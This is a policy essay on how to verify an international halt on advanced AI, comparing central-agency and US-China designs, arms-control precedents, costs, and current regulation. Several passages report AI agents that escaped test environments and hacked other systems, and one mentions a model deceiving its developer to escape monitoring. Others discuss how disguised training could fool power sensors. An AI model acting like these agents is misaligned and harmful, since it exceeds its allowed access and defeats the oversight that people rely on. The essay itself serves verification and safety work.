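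These reasons support the new design, but they don't explain why the drafters abandoned the old one. The most likely explanation is that they decided neither great power would let other countries outvote it, though this is only an inference. On the ISIA's council, the ten elected members could outvote all five permanent ones. The notes to the November draft still compare its council to the board that governs the IAEA, which has 35 members and no vetoes. That comparison fits only the first draft and is probably left over from it.

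### Precedents from two countries to nearly two hundred

The United States and the Soviet Union verified their missile treaties without an international agency. Under START I, a 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, each side watched the other by satellite and sent its own inspectors, who made hundreds of visits in the first few years. A joint commission discussed complaints in private and decided by consensus. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compare these treaties with four other security arrangements in *Governing dual-use technologies*, and report that diplomacy and the commission resolved the disputes under START I.

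The last treaty in the series, New START, shows how quickly such a system can stop. Inspections paused during the COVID-19 pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them. In February 2023 it suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, a dispute unrelated to missile numbers. The United States then revoked Russian inspectors' visas. Both governments said they would keep to the limits, but neither could send inspectors to the other's bases. The treaty expired in 2026.

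The IAEA and the OPCW, which verify the nuclear and chemical treaties, are at the other end of the range. Fisher and Mayhew (2023) report that the IAEA applied safeguards in 185 states at the end of 2021. Thirteen of the 35 seats on its board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the members elect the other 22. The OPCW's 41-member council similarly combines regional quotas with seats for countries with large chemical industries. The ISIA's council follows this pattern.

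An agency's inspectors can sometimes keep working after governments fall out. After the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, the IAEA continued its inspections and at first confirmed that Iran was still complying. The inspections gave other governments reliable information for several more years, but they did not bring the United States back, and Iran later reduced the inspectors' access.

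Some arrangements combine the two approaches. In 1991 Brazil and Argentina, which had both pursued secret nuclear programmes, created a joint inspection agency. Each country's inspectors visit the other's sites, and the IAEA inspects both countries as well. Under the nuclear test ban treaty, an international network of sensors sends its data to every member and its analysts flag suspicious events, but each government judges for itself whether an event was a nuclear test. The CTB would also supply data to national analysts, but only two governments would have a right to all of it.

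The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls on weapons and sensitive technology, shows the risk of adding members to a council that works by consensus. Russia has used its vote to obstruct updates to the control lists, and the other members have no formal way to expel it. Because of the obstruction, some have imposed new controls outside the group. If Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands joined the November draft's council, each with a veto, it could easily reach the same deadlock.

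### The case for a central verifier and the case against

A central agency could apply one standard everywhere. Under parallel verification, American analysts might classify a Chinese data centre's work as disguised training while Chinese analysts called it ordinary inference, and nobody would have the authority to settle the dispute. Supporters of parallel verification can reply that a single standard would have the same blind spots everywhere, so a government that learned to falsify the readings of the agency's power meters could do so at every site.

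Parallel verification gives less of a double check than it seems to, at least on the two great powers. American intelligence will not expose a secret American project, so China is the only one of the two with a reason to look for it. Suppose any honest verifier would have an 80 per cent chance of finding such a project. If an independent agency were looking as well as China, and its mistakes were unrelated to China's, the chance of finding the project would rise from 80 to 96 per cent (1 − 0.2²). The CTB might also find it, but would have to share its evidence with Washington, which could veto whatever the council proposed to do.

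Other governments are also more likely to believe an agency than an accuser's own spies. The IAEA's finding that the Niger letters were forged gave other governments good grounds for refusing to support the invasion of Iraq. The Security Council never authorised the invasion, though it went ahead anyway.

Speed is a better argument for the great powers. The United States created its On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988 to carry out the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and its inspectors were working in the Soviet Union by July. The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force four years after governments first signed it, and its inspectors started work only then. An AI agreement that needed inspectors at the largest data centres on its first day could not wait for a new international agency to recruit them.

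Once an agency exists, it need not be slow to decide. The ISIA's council, for example, would seek consensus on technical changes for only 24 hours before voting. A council of two can decide faster when its members agree, but a disagreement may block a decision indefinitely.

Powerful members can also capture an agency. In April 2002 the OPCW's members dismissed its first director-general, José Bustani, after a campaign by the United States, which paid more than a fifth of the budget. American officials accused him of mismanagement. Bustani said they wanted to stop him from bringing Iraq into the convention, which could have put chemical inspectors there before the war. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. The ISIA's head would be vulnerable to similar pressure, since two-thirds of the council could remove them. The two great powers would control the CTB openly, which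 is the only reason it would avoid hidden capture.

Parallel verification would probably make leaks more likely. If the CTB, Washington and Beijing each held the same files, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of a break-in every year, there would be about a 14 per cent chance each year that thieves reached at least one copy. The first draft also lets members keep their own satellites and analysts, but it doesn't give Washington and Beijing everything the agency learns.

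The United States and China will probably trust only their own analysts on a matter of national survival. This is the hardest objection to answer against making a central agency the main verifier, but such an agency would not stop them from using those analysts. The practical disagreement is about who may enter a site, who sees the raw data, and whose finding has legal force.

Negotiators could divide this authority between the agency and the great powers. American and Chinese inspectors could visit each other's declared data centres together with agency staff, and all three could receive the readings. In other countries, the agency would do most of the verification. It would also publish findings on every member, including the United States and China, and no country could veto them. Both governments would keep their vetoes over penalties, so they would give up less than under the first draft.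 If they recalled their inspectors, the agency's might remain, although the host country could expel them too.

### How far does the IAEA comparison go?

Public figures including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have suggested the IAEA as a model for governing AI. Critics usually answer that AI is too different from nuclear technology, that the rules would be too hard to enforce, or that companies rather than states do most of the AI work. Krawec instead examines 24 of the IAEA's verification tools one by one. She asks how technically difficult an AI version of each would be, whether it would need cooperation between countries, who would be willing to use it, and how soon it could be ready.

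Her paper discusses three tools in detail. She rates the public database of open sources as highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. She gives a voluntary reporting scheme a medium feasibility rating. The IAEA lets states report more than they must, and more often, for instance by sending trade data monthly instead of yearly. AI companies could likewise publish summaries of their computing use or announce outside audits, but only if they chose to.

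Krawec gives a low rating to the physical inventory listing, an itemised account of all the nuclear material at a site. The AI version would list chips, processors, memory, network equipment and cooling systems. She rates it low because no agency has the power to demand such a list. Either MIRI draft would create an agency with that power, so under a treaty the listing would become one of the most practical tools. Krawec's list is also broader than MIRI's register, which covers only chips and the connections between them. A site with cooling for 5,000 chips but only 3,000 on its register would deserve a visit to check for undeclared chips.

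The IAEA uses these inventories to check that material has not disappeared. The same method works for chips:

expected stock = opening stock + arrivals − departures

If a site began the year with 40,000 H100s, received 5,000 and shipped out 2,000, inspectors should find 43,000. If they counted 42,600, the missing 400 could reach the ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about a month. Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because inspectors can count them exactly and read their serial numbers, whereas every measurement of plutonium has some error.

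Wasil's *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Lawfare, 2024) raises different doubts. Governments founded the IAEA after atomic bombs destroyed two cities, but experts still disagree about whether and when AI could cause a comparable disaster. The IAEA and the OPCW also depend on governments to enforce their findings. Russia protected Syria in the Security Council, and the United States left the Iran nuclear deal. Wasil concludes that compliance will vary with politics, and that an agreement should aim to buy time for safety research rather than delay advanced AI forever.

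These are mainly objections to relying on an agency for enforcement. Wasil thinks well of the agencies' inspections, which have given governments valuable information. Handing verification to the great powers would not solve the enforcement problem either, because the most powerful violators could still block action against themselves.

An agency can also lose its members' support for looking beyond declared sites. When the IAEA explained its plan to consider each state's nuclear programme as a whole, some members reacted angrily. According to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, they challenged its authority to verify that a state had no undeclared nuclear material. An AI treaty should explicitly give the agency authority to check for undeclared AI activity, so that members cannot dispute it later.

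### Smaller states

Most countries have no spy satellites and few analysts who could recognise a secret AI project. In a post on states outside the agreement, MIRI acknowledges that monitoring would be expensive for smaller countries relative to their economies. It proposes that the founding members do the costly early work and that countries that join get access to shared computing for beneficial uses. The November draft also exempts smaller members from paying into the agency's regular budget.

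In return, they would have almost no power. They could attend council discussions only by invitation, and the council could amend the agreement without their consent. A state that objected could only withdraw and give up its large chip clusters. Smaller states would also have little protection if the two great powers cooperated too closely. The CTB can authorise training runs above the ban's threshold for activities its director considers safe, subject to the council's veto. If Washington and Beijing wanted a joint project, they could appoint a director who would approve it, and other members would have no right to see the evidence.

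The first draft requires two-thirds of the council to approve such an exception, so at least five elected members would have to agree. Individual small states would still rarely have a seat. If all 193 UN members joined, 188 would compete for the five elected seats that open each year, so an average country would serve once every 38 years. Small states' main protection would be the right to elect the council, vote on the budget and block amendments.

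A few smaller countries could demand much more because the chip industry depends on them. Scher and colleagues expect that states with "specific leverage over AI development" may join the November council. The Netherlands could use its control of advanced lithography machines to ask for a seat, and South Korea could do the same with its memory chips. Countries without such an industry would have to rely on the elected seats of a body like the ISIA.

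### Taiwan

Taiwan, the home of TSMC, has more leverage than any of them. But China claims the island, and most governments do not recognise it as a state. Both drafts propose to copy an existing nuclear arrangement, in which Taiwan admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by its principles.

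This precedent suits the first draft much better. The IAEA can work in Taiwan because its inspectors do not represent Beijing. Under the November draft, Chinese officials would have to approve monitored training runs on site and could serve as auditors in sensitive organisations. Taiwan would understandably be reluctant to let them into its laboratories or chip factories, which China might want to copy, seize or sabotage. China might reject any agreement that treated Taiwan as a separate party. An agency with its own inspectors could send people from countries that both sides accepted, so Taiwan is a strong reason to give even the CTB a permanent inspectorate.

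The nuclear precedent also shows why national intelligence would still matter. Taiwan secretly worked towards a bomb while the IAEA was inspecting its reactors. The United States forced it to stop in 1988, after Chang Hsien-yi, a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist and CIA informant, fled to America.

### Staff, money and skills

Existing agencies are small for the work they do. In the mid-2020s the IAEA had roughly 2,500 staff, a few hundred of them inspectors, and spent about €150 million a year from its regular budget on verification. It monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to Scher and colleagues. The OPCW had about 500 staff and an annual budget of around €80 million. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and a support office of three people.

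An AI agency's costs would depend mostly on how often inspectors had to be at each site. The estimates in the table are based on 500 declared sites and a cost of $250,000 a year for each inspector, including travel and housing. Keeping one inspector on duty day and night takes about five employees. The estimate for monthly visits is based on each inspector spending 120 days a year in the field.

| Human presence at 500 sites | Inspectors | Yearly cost |
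|---|---|---|
| Two people visit for two days each month | 200 | $50 million |
| Two people work there during office hours | 1,000 | $250 million |
| Two people are on duty at all times | 5,000 | $1.25 billion |
| The US and China each keep two people on duty at all times | 10,000 | $2.5 billion |

Until sensors are reliable, monthly visits to a large data centre would be far too rare, so an agency that started soon would need something closer to the staffing in the third row, which is twice the IAEA's entire staff. That would still be affordable, since its $1.25 billion cost is about the price of 40,000 H100s in 2025. Full parallel verification would double the cost, although the two countries could save money by sending one inspector each.

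Both great powers would pay heavily under either draft. On the UN's current scale, the United States contributes 22 per cent and China about 20 per cent. If the ISIA followed that scale closely, they would supply roughly two-fifths of its budget. They would fund the CTB entirely, so either country could cripple the CTB by paying late, without having to use a veto.

The agency would find it harder to recruit the right people than to raise the money. Most inspectors could be technicians who count chips, check seals and trace cables. But the agency would also need engineers who can recognise disguised training, programmers who can read a laboratory's code, and specialists in chips, cryptography and power systems. Its other offices would need intelligence analysts, interviewers and lawyers. Many people with these skills work for AI companies, which pay far more than international agencies do.

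The agency could hire several hundred researchers who lost their jobs because of a ban. But many would still have friends at their former companies, own shares in them or know their secrets, so the agency should not send them to inspect those companies or their closest rivals.

Pay may not be enough to attract them. In 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, an American plan for international control of atomic energy, warned that an agency with only "a negative and policing function" would have trouble recruiting good people. It proposed that the same agency also develop peaceful uses of the atom. Wasil and colleagues draw the same lesson for AI. Both drafts offer some creative work, since the agencies would develop better verification technology. Members of the ISIA could also fund research on AI safety. Scientists who did that research would understand new models better than full-time inspectors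 and could help decide when to change the thresholds.

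## What could be set up before a treaty exists?

As of December 2026, the United States and China have a dialogue on AI and an agreement to warn each other of serious incidents. Neither limits AI development or lets one country check on the other. But regulators in Europe and some American states are gaining powers over AI companies. Under several proposals, the United States and China would start with small exchanges.

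### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September. The Chinese list of outcomes, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), says the dialogue will "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI". The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announces the same two things but calls the technology "super intelligence". The US government says both leaders agreed to use that name, but the Chinese list still says "AI". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, which is far broader than what MIRI means by superintelligence, so negotiators would have to define the word before they could ban anything by that name.

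US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the channel to Chinese officials five days before the visit ended, and kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The Americans had in mind incidents that threaten national security. But the fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. By mid-November, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

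An accident in June 2026 shows why the definition matters. During an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The US government might see no reason to tell China about such a case. But if the model had entered a Chinese hospital's network, Chinese officials could have mistaken it for an American attack, and an early warning would have been very useful.

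Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement that the two had agreed no major military operation should start without a human being involved. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI risks and said AI should always remain under human control, but it mentions no agreement about military decisions. The two leaders may well have agreed in conversation, but a promise reported by only one side is a poor basis for accusing the other of breaking it.

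*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes in its headline that neither side has explained how the promise would work. It would be very hard for inspectors to check, because a command system that requires an officer's approval can look the same as one that does not, and engineers could switch between the two with a software update.

Verification would need a precise rule, a declaration of what each side is doing, and a way to check that declaration. The United States and China have none of these for AI. The American government also opposes the kind of agency that MIRI's first draft describes. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Euronews ran the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*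 (2026). For now, direct exchanges between the two countries have better prospects than a new international body.

### How an alert channel could grow

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in each capital, joined by a dedicated link. The centers began as a way to avoid accidents, and their staff sent notices of missile launches. They also sent the declarations and inspection notices that the missile treaties required. A channel for AI incident alerts could expand in the same way. The officials who run it could later send chip registers and notices of training runs, using message formats that both sides had already tested.

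*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the American think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a fuller structure, with a coordinating group and subgroups of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and company representatives, introduced in phases. It borrows its format from the talks that the two countries' armed forces hold about encounters at sea. The dialogue would include a joint review after each incident. A review would produce more evidence than an alert, because the country that suffered the incident could compare the other's explanation with its own computer logs.

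A communication channel between governments is useful only if somebody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, argue for regular contact before a crisis. The two governments could start with weekly test messages and a practice incident every few months, neither of which would reveal secrets.

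Deciding what the dialogue should cover is harder. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) favours limited sharing of such methods, including tests of whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control. Sharing tests could make both countries' models safer, but it would not show either country whether the other had used them. It also carries some risk, because a detailed test for dangerous biological knowledge reveals some of that knowledge.

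### The Safe AI Forum paper

On 24 November, twelve authors from China, the United States and Europe published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) through the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that organises international meetings of AI scientists. The paper draws lessons from past cooperation and asks how broad aims can become "concrete, checkable claims". Nothing the US and Chinese governments have announced includes that step. An inspector can check a claim that a company tested a certain model on a certain date, or that a building contains 9,600 chips, but cannot check a promise to keep AI under human control.

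The paper distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification and treats them as complementary. The table groups methods described earlier under those headings, and the claims in it are invented.

| Approach | Example of a claim | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight-based | The company tested this model for biological risks before release | Auditors' reports and interviews | The rival may distrust the auditors |
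| Proof-based | The released model is the one the auditors tested | Cryptographic fingerprints of the weights | A proof covers only what the company declares |
| Infrastructure-based | This cluster ran only inference in March | Power sensors and network taps | The host may disguise its work or alter the device |

The claims depend on one another. An audit and a matching fingerprint are each of little use alone, because the company could release a different model from the one audited, or the fingerprint could match a model that nobody audited. The third claim helps to show that the company was not training another model on the same chips, but it does not cover any other building.

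Shih and colleagues say that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, testing and work with governments and companies. Their caution is justified, because none of them can commit a government and scholars agree much more easily than security officials do. But a Chinese official who distrusts an American design may be more willing to read one that Chinese researchers helped to write.

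They also recommend developing verification methods that both sides trust. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with some of the same authors, explains why this may be a good place to start. Joint research on AI safety can speed up dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. Bucknall and colleagues judge each area of research by these risks and find that work on verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. For example, teaching a rival to build a better power meter does little to improve the rival's AI models, but it does reveal what the meter can miss. Each side would therefore have to assume that the other knew the weaknesses of anything they designed together.

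### What regulators can already demand from companies

The European Union has the strongest legal powers over general-purpose AI. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training has passed or will pass 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, if necessary with access to the source code. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission had that month also gained the power to restrict a model's access to the European market and to fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

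An international agency could use much of this. The notification rule resembles the MIRI drafts' duty to report training runs, though its threshold is a thousand times higher and developers do not have to wait for approval. European officials would also gain practice evaluating models whose owners might prefer to deny them access.

The EU's AI Act may soon face its first serious test. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act does not cover these cases, because it exempts research.

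The exemption applies to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not to testing in real-world conditions. The companies could argue that they never intended a real-world test. The Commission could answer that an agent which hacks a real computer is operating in real-world conditions, whatever its developers intended. If the exemption covers everything before release, European officials have little power over the internal models that an agency would most need to know about. China's 2023 rules on generative AI have a similar gap, since they do not apply to developers who offer no service to the public.

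American states have concentrated on disclosure. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois goes furthest, with a July 2026 law that, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

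These rules could help fill the gap in the US-China channel. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control over a model, if it causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The two governments could adapt that list, though they would need to send warnings within hours. California's compute threshold is less useful, because it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and, by Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were below that level.

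All these laws depend on a government that wants to find violations. It can send officials with a warrant, take the company to court and fine it. A rival state cannot do any of this to another government, and has no right to see what a regulator found. The Commission must also protect trade secrets, and the AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. China might learn nothing from an audit that satisfies the Illinois attorney general, and its officials could reasonably suspect that an American auditor would overlook a secret federal project.

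Nuclear inspection offers a way to connect national or regional oversight with international inspection. Countries in the Non-Proliferation Treaty keep national accounts of their nuclear material, and the IAEA checks those accounts with its own measurements. In the European Union, inspectors from Euratom, the regional nuclear body, work alongside the IAEA's. An AI agency could similarly repeat some of the tests in a European evaluation or an Illinois audit, but only if somebody has kept the records. Regulators could therefore require companies to preserve their training logs now and deposit fingerprints of them with a third party, so that a future agency could check the logs against the fingerprints.

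### Which steps produce evidence that a rival can check?

MIRI describes a six-stage path to a halt. Scher and colleagues would start with domestic chip tracking and a promise to avoid certain uses of AI, followed by advance notice of training runs. The table compares these steps with the others under discussion.

| Step | What the rival receives | What it could check |
|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | A short message | Only incidents that reached its own systems |
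| Exchange of testing methods | Tests to run on its own models | Nothing about the other side's conduct |
| Promise to avoid certain uses | A public statement | Attacks that it detects and can trace |
| Chip tracking at home | Nothing, unless the government shares its totals | Shared totals, against sales records |
| Advance notice of training runs | The place, date and size of each run | That a large site exists and is in use |
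| Chip counts with reciprocal visits | Serial numbers at named sites | The number of chips at those sites |

Advance notice of training runs is the first step on MIRI's path that gives a rival a specific claim about AI development. The notice is limited evidence, because satellites can confirm that a large data centre is running but not that it is training a model. A power sensor at the site might confirm training, so notice would be much more useful if each side let the other place a sensor at one or two of the data centres named in its notices.

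Counting chips at each other's data centres would give two countries firm evidence sooner, because it needs no new technology. Each country could name three commercial data centres, declare how many chips they contain and let the other's inspectors count a sample. The countries could choose sites that satellites had already found, so the visits would reveal little about their location. Inspectors would learn whether the other side's declarations were accurate and whether its officials cooperated, though they would learn nothing about secret sites. Both governments would also discover practical problems with visas, equipment and access while little depended on the inspections.

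American export controls complicate even a register of chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Enforcing such rules requires records of who owns and uses chips, the same records a verification agency would want. But Washington collects them to hold China back, so Beijing has little reason to help complete them. A register based on American sales would also miss Chinese-made chips, which may be a growing share of China's supply. Bessent told CNBC that China was ordering few of the H200s it could buy under licence while it tried to build its own supply, according to AsiaOne.

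### A joint trial

The two sides could improve verification methods by running a trial in which each tries to fool the other. Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that in July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Amodo argues that similar tools made cooperation on nuclear weapons possible.

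In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The United States did not ratify it at first, partly because officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. The Americans wanted to put a cable near each explosion to measure the shock wave, while the Soviets preferred seismometers. In 1988 the two governments tried both methods. Soviet scientists measured an explosion in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured one in Kazakhstan the next month. The results helped negotiators finish new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December.

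An AI version could use 128 H100s in a third country. One team would hide training among declared inference, and the other would try to detect it with power sensors and network taps. After a month they would swap roles. Both would use openly released models, so neither would risk exposing its own. At $3 per chip per hour, three months would cost about $830,000, not counting staff and equipment. Harack and colleagues want the parties eventually to build a neutral data centre for checking secret material, and a trial like this would show whether they could run one together.

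The trial would measure how often sensors miss disguised training, and how often they raise false alarms, when a determined government team is trying to fool them. Current figures come from researchers who devised the disguises themselves. Results from 128 chips might not hold for 100,000, and each team might withhold its best techniques. The Chinese team might also need an exemption from the new American limits on overseas data centres.

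### Do small steps help, or waste time?

Supporters of gradual steps argue that officials learn to trust a process by using it. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that working-level contacts could make stability between China and the United States "more durable and institutionalized" (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). The two governments' previous official talks on AI were in May 2024. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, wants the new dialogue to move quickly and with a clear purpose. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that rivalry over chips, talent and military uses makes any such talks vulnerable to suspicion about motives and access.

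A small step can also reduce trust if nobody can check it. In September 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking to help its companies. Private security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, although the decline had begun before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. China denied it, and the two governments had no agreed way to settle the facts. The November understanding on military AI could easily lead to the same kind of dispute.

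Critics also object that small steps use up time. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, believes efforts to control AI need time more than anything else. A modest agreement can also reduce the pressure for a larger one. After the 1963 treaty moved nuclear tests underground, radioactive fallout stopped alarming the public, and governments took another 33 years to agree on a complete ban.

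The harm from waiting to track chips depends on how many go missing in the meantime and how quickly the number needed for a dangerous project falls. Suppose that 140,000 H100s are already missing, which is CNAS's median estimate for smuggling into China in 2024, and that another 140,000 disappear each year until governments begin tracking chips. Suppose also that a dangerous secret project needs 10,000 chips today, and that better methods cut that number by two-thirds each year.

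| Years from now | Chips one project needs | Possible projects if tracking starts now | Possible projects without tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 14 | 14 |
| 1 | 3,333 | 42 | 84 |
| 2 | 1,111 | 126 | 378 |
| 4 | 123 | 1,134 | 5,670 |

The last two columns show how many projects the missing chips could supply, not how many anyone would start. They ignore chips that wear out or that honest owners would later register. On these estimates, starting to track chips now would cut the number of possible projects by two-thirds after two years and by four-fifths after four. But even with perfect tracking, better methods alone would raise the number ninefold in two years.

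The critics are therefore right about steps that consist only of talk, but partly wrong about chip tracking, because it makes a later agreement easier to enforce even if that agreement comes slowly. The United States and China could each begin at home without trusting the other. The United States could require sellers and data centres to report the serial numbers of AI chips, and China could do the same for the chips its companies make and import. If both kept the records in a common format and deposited digital fingerprints of them every quarter, inspectors could later check whether either side had altered its past records.
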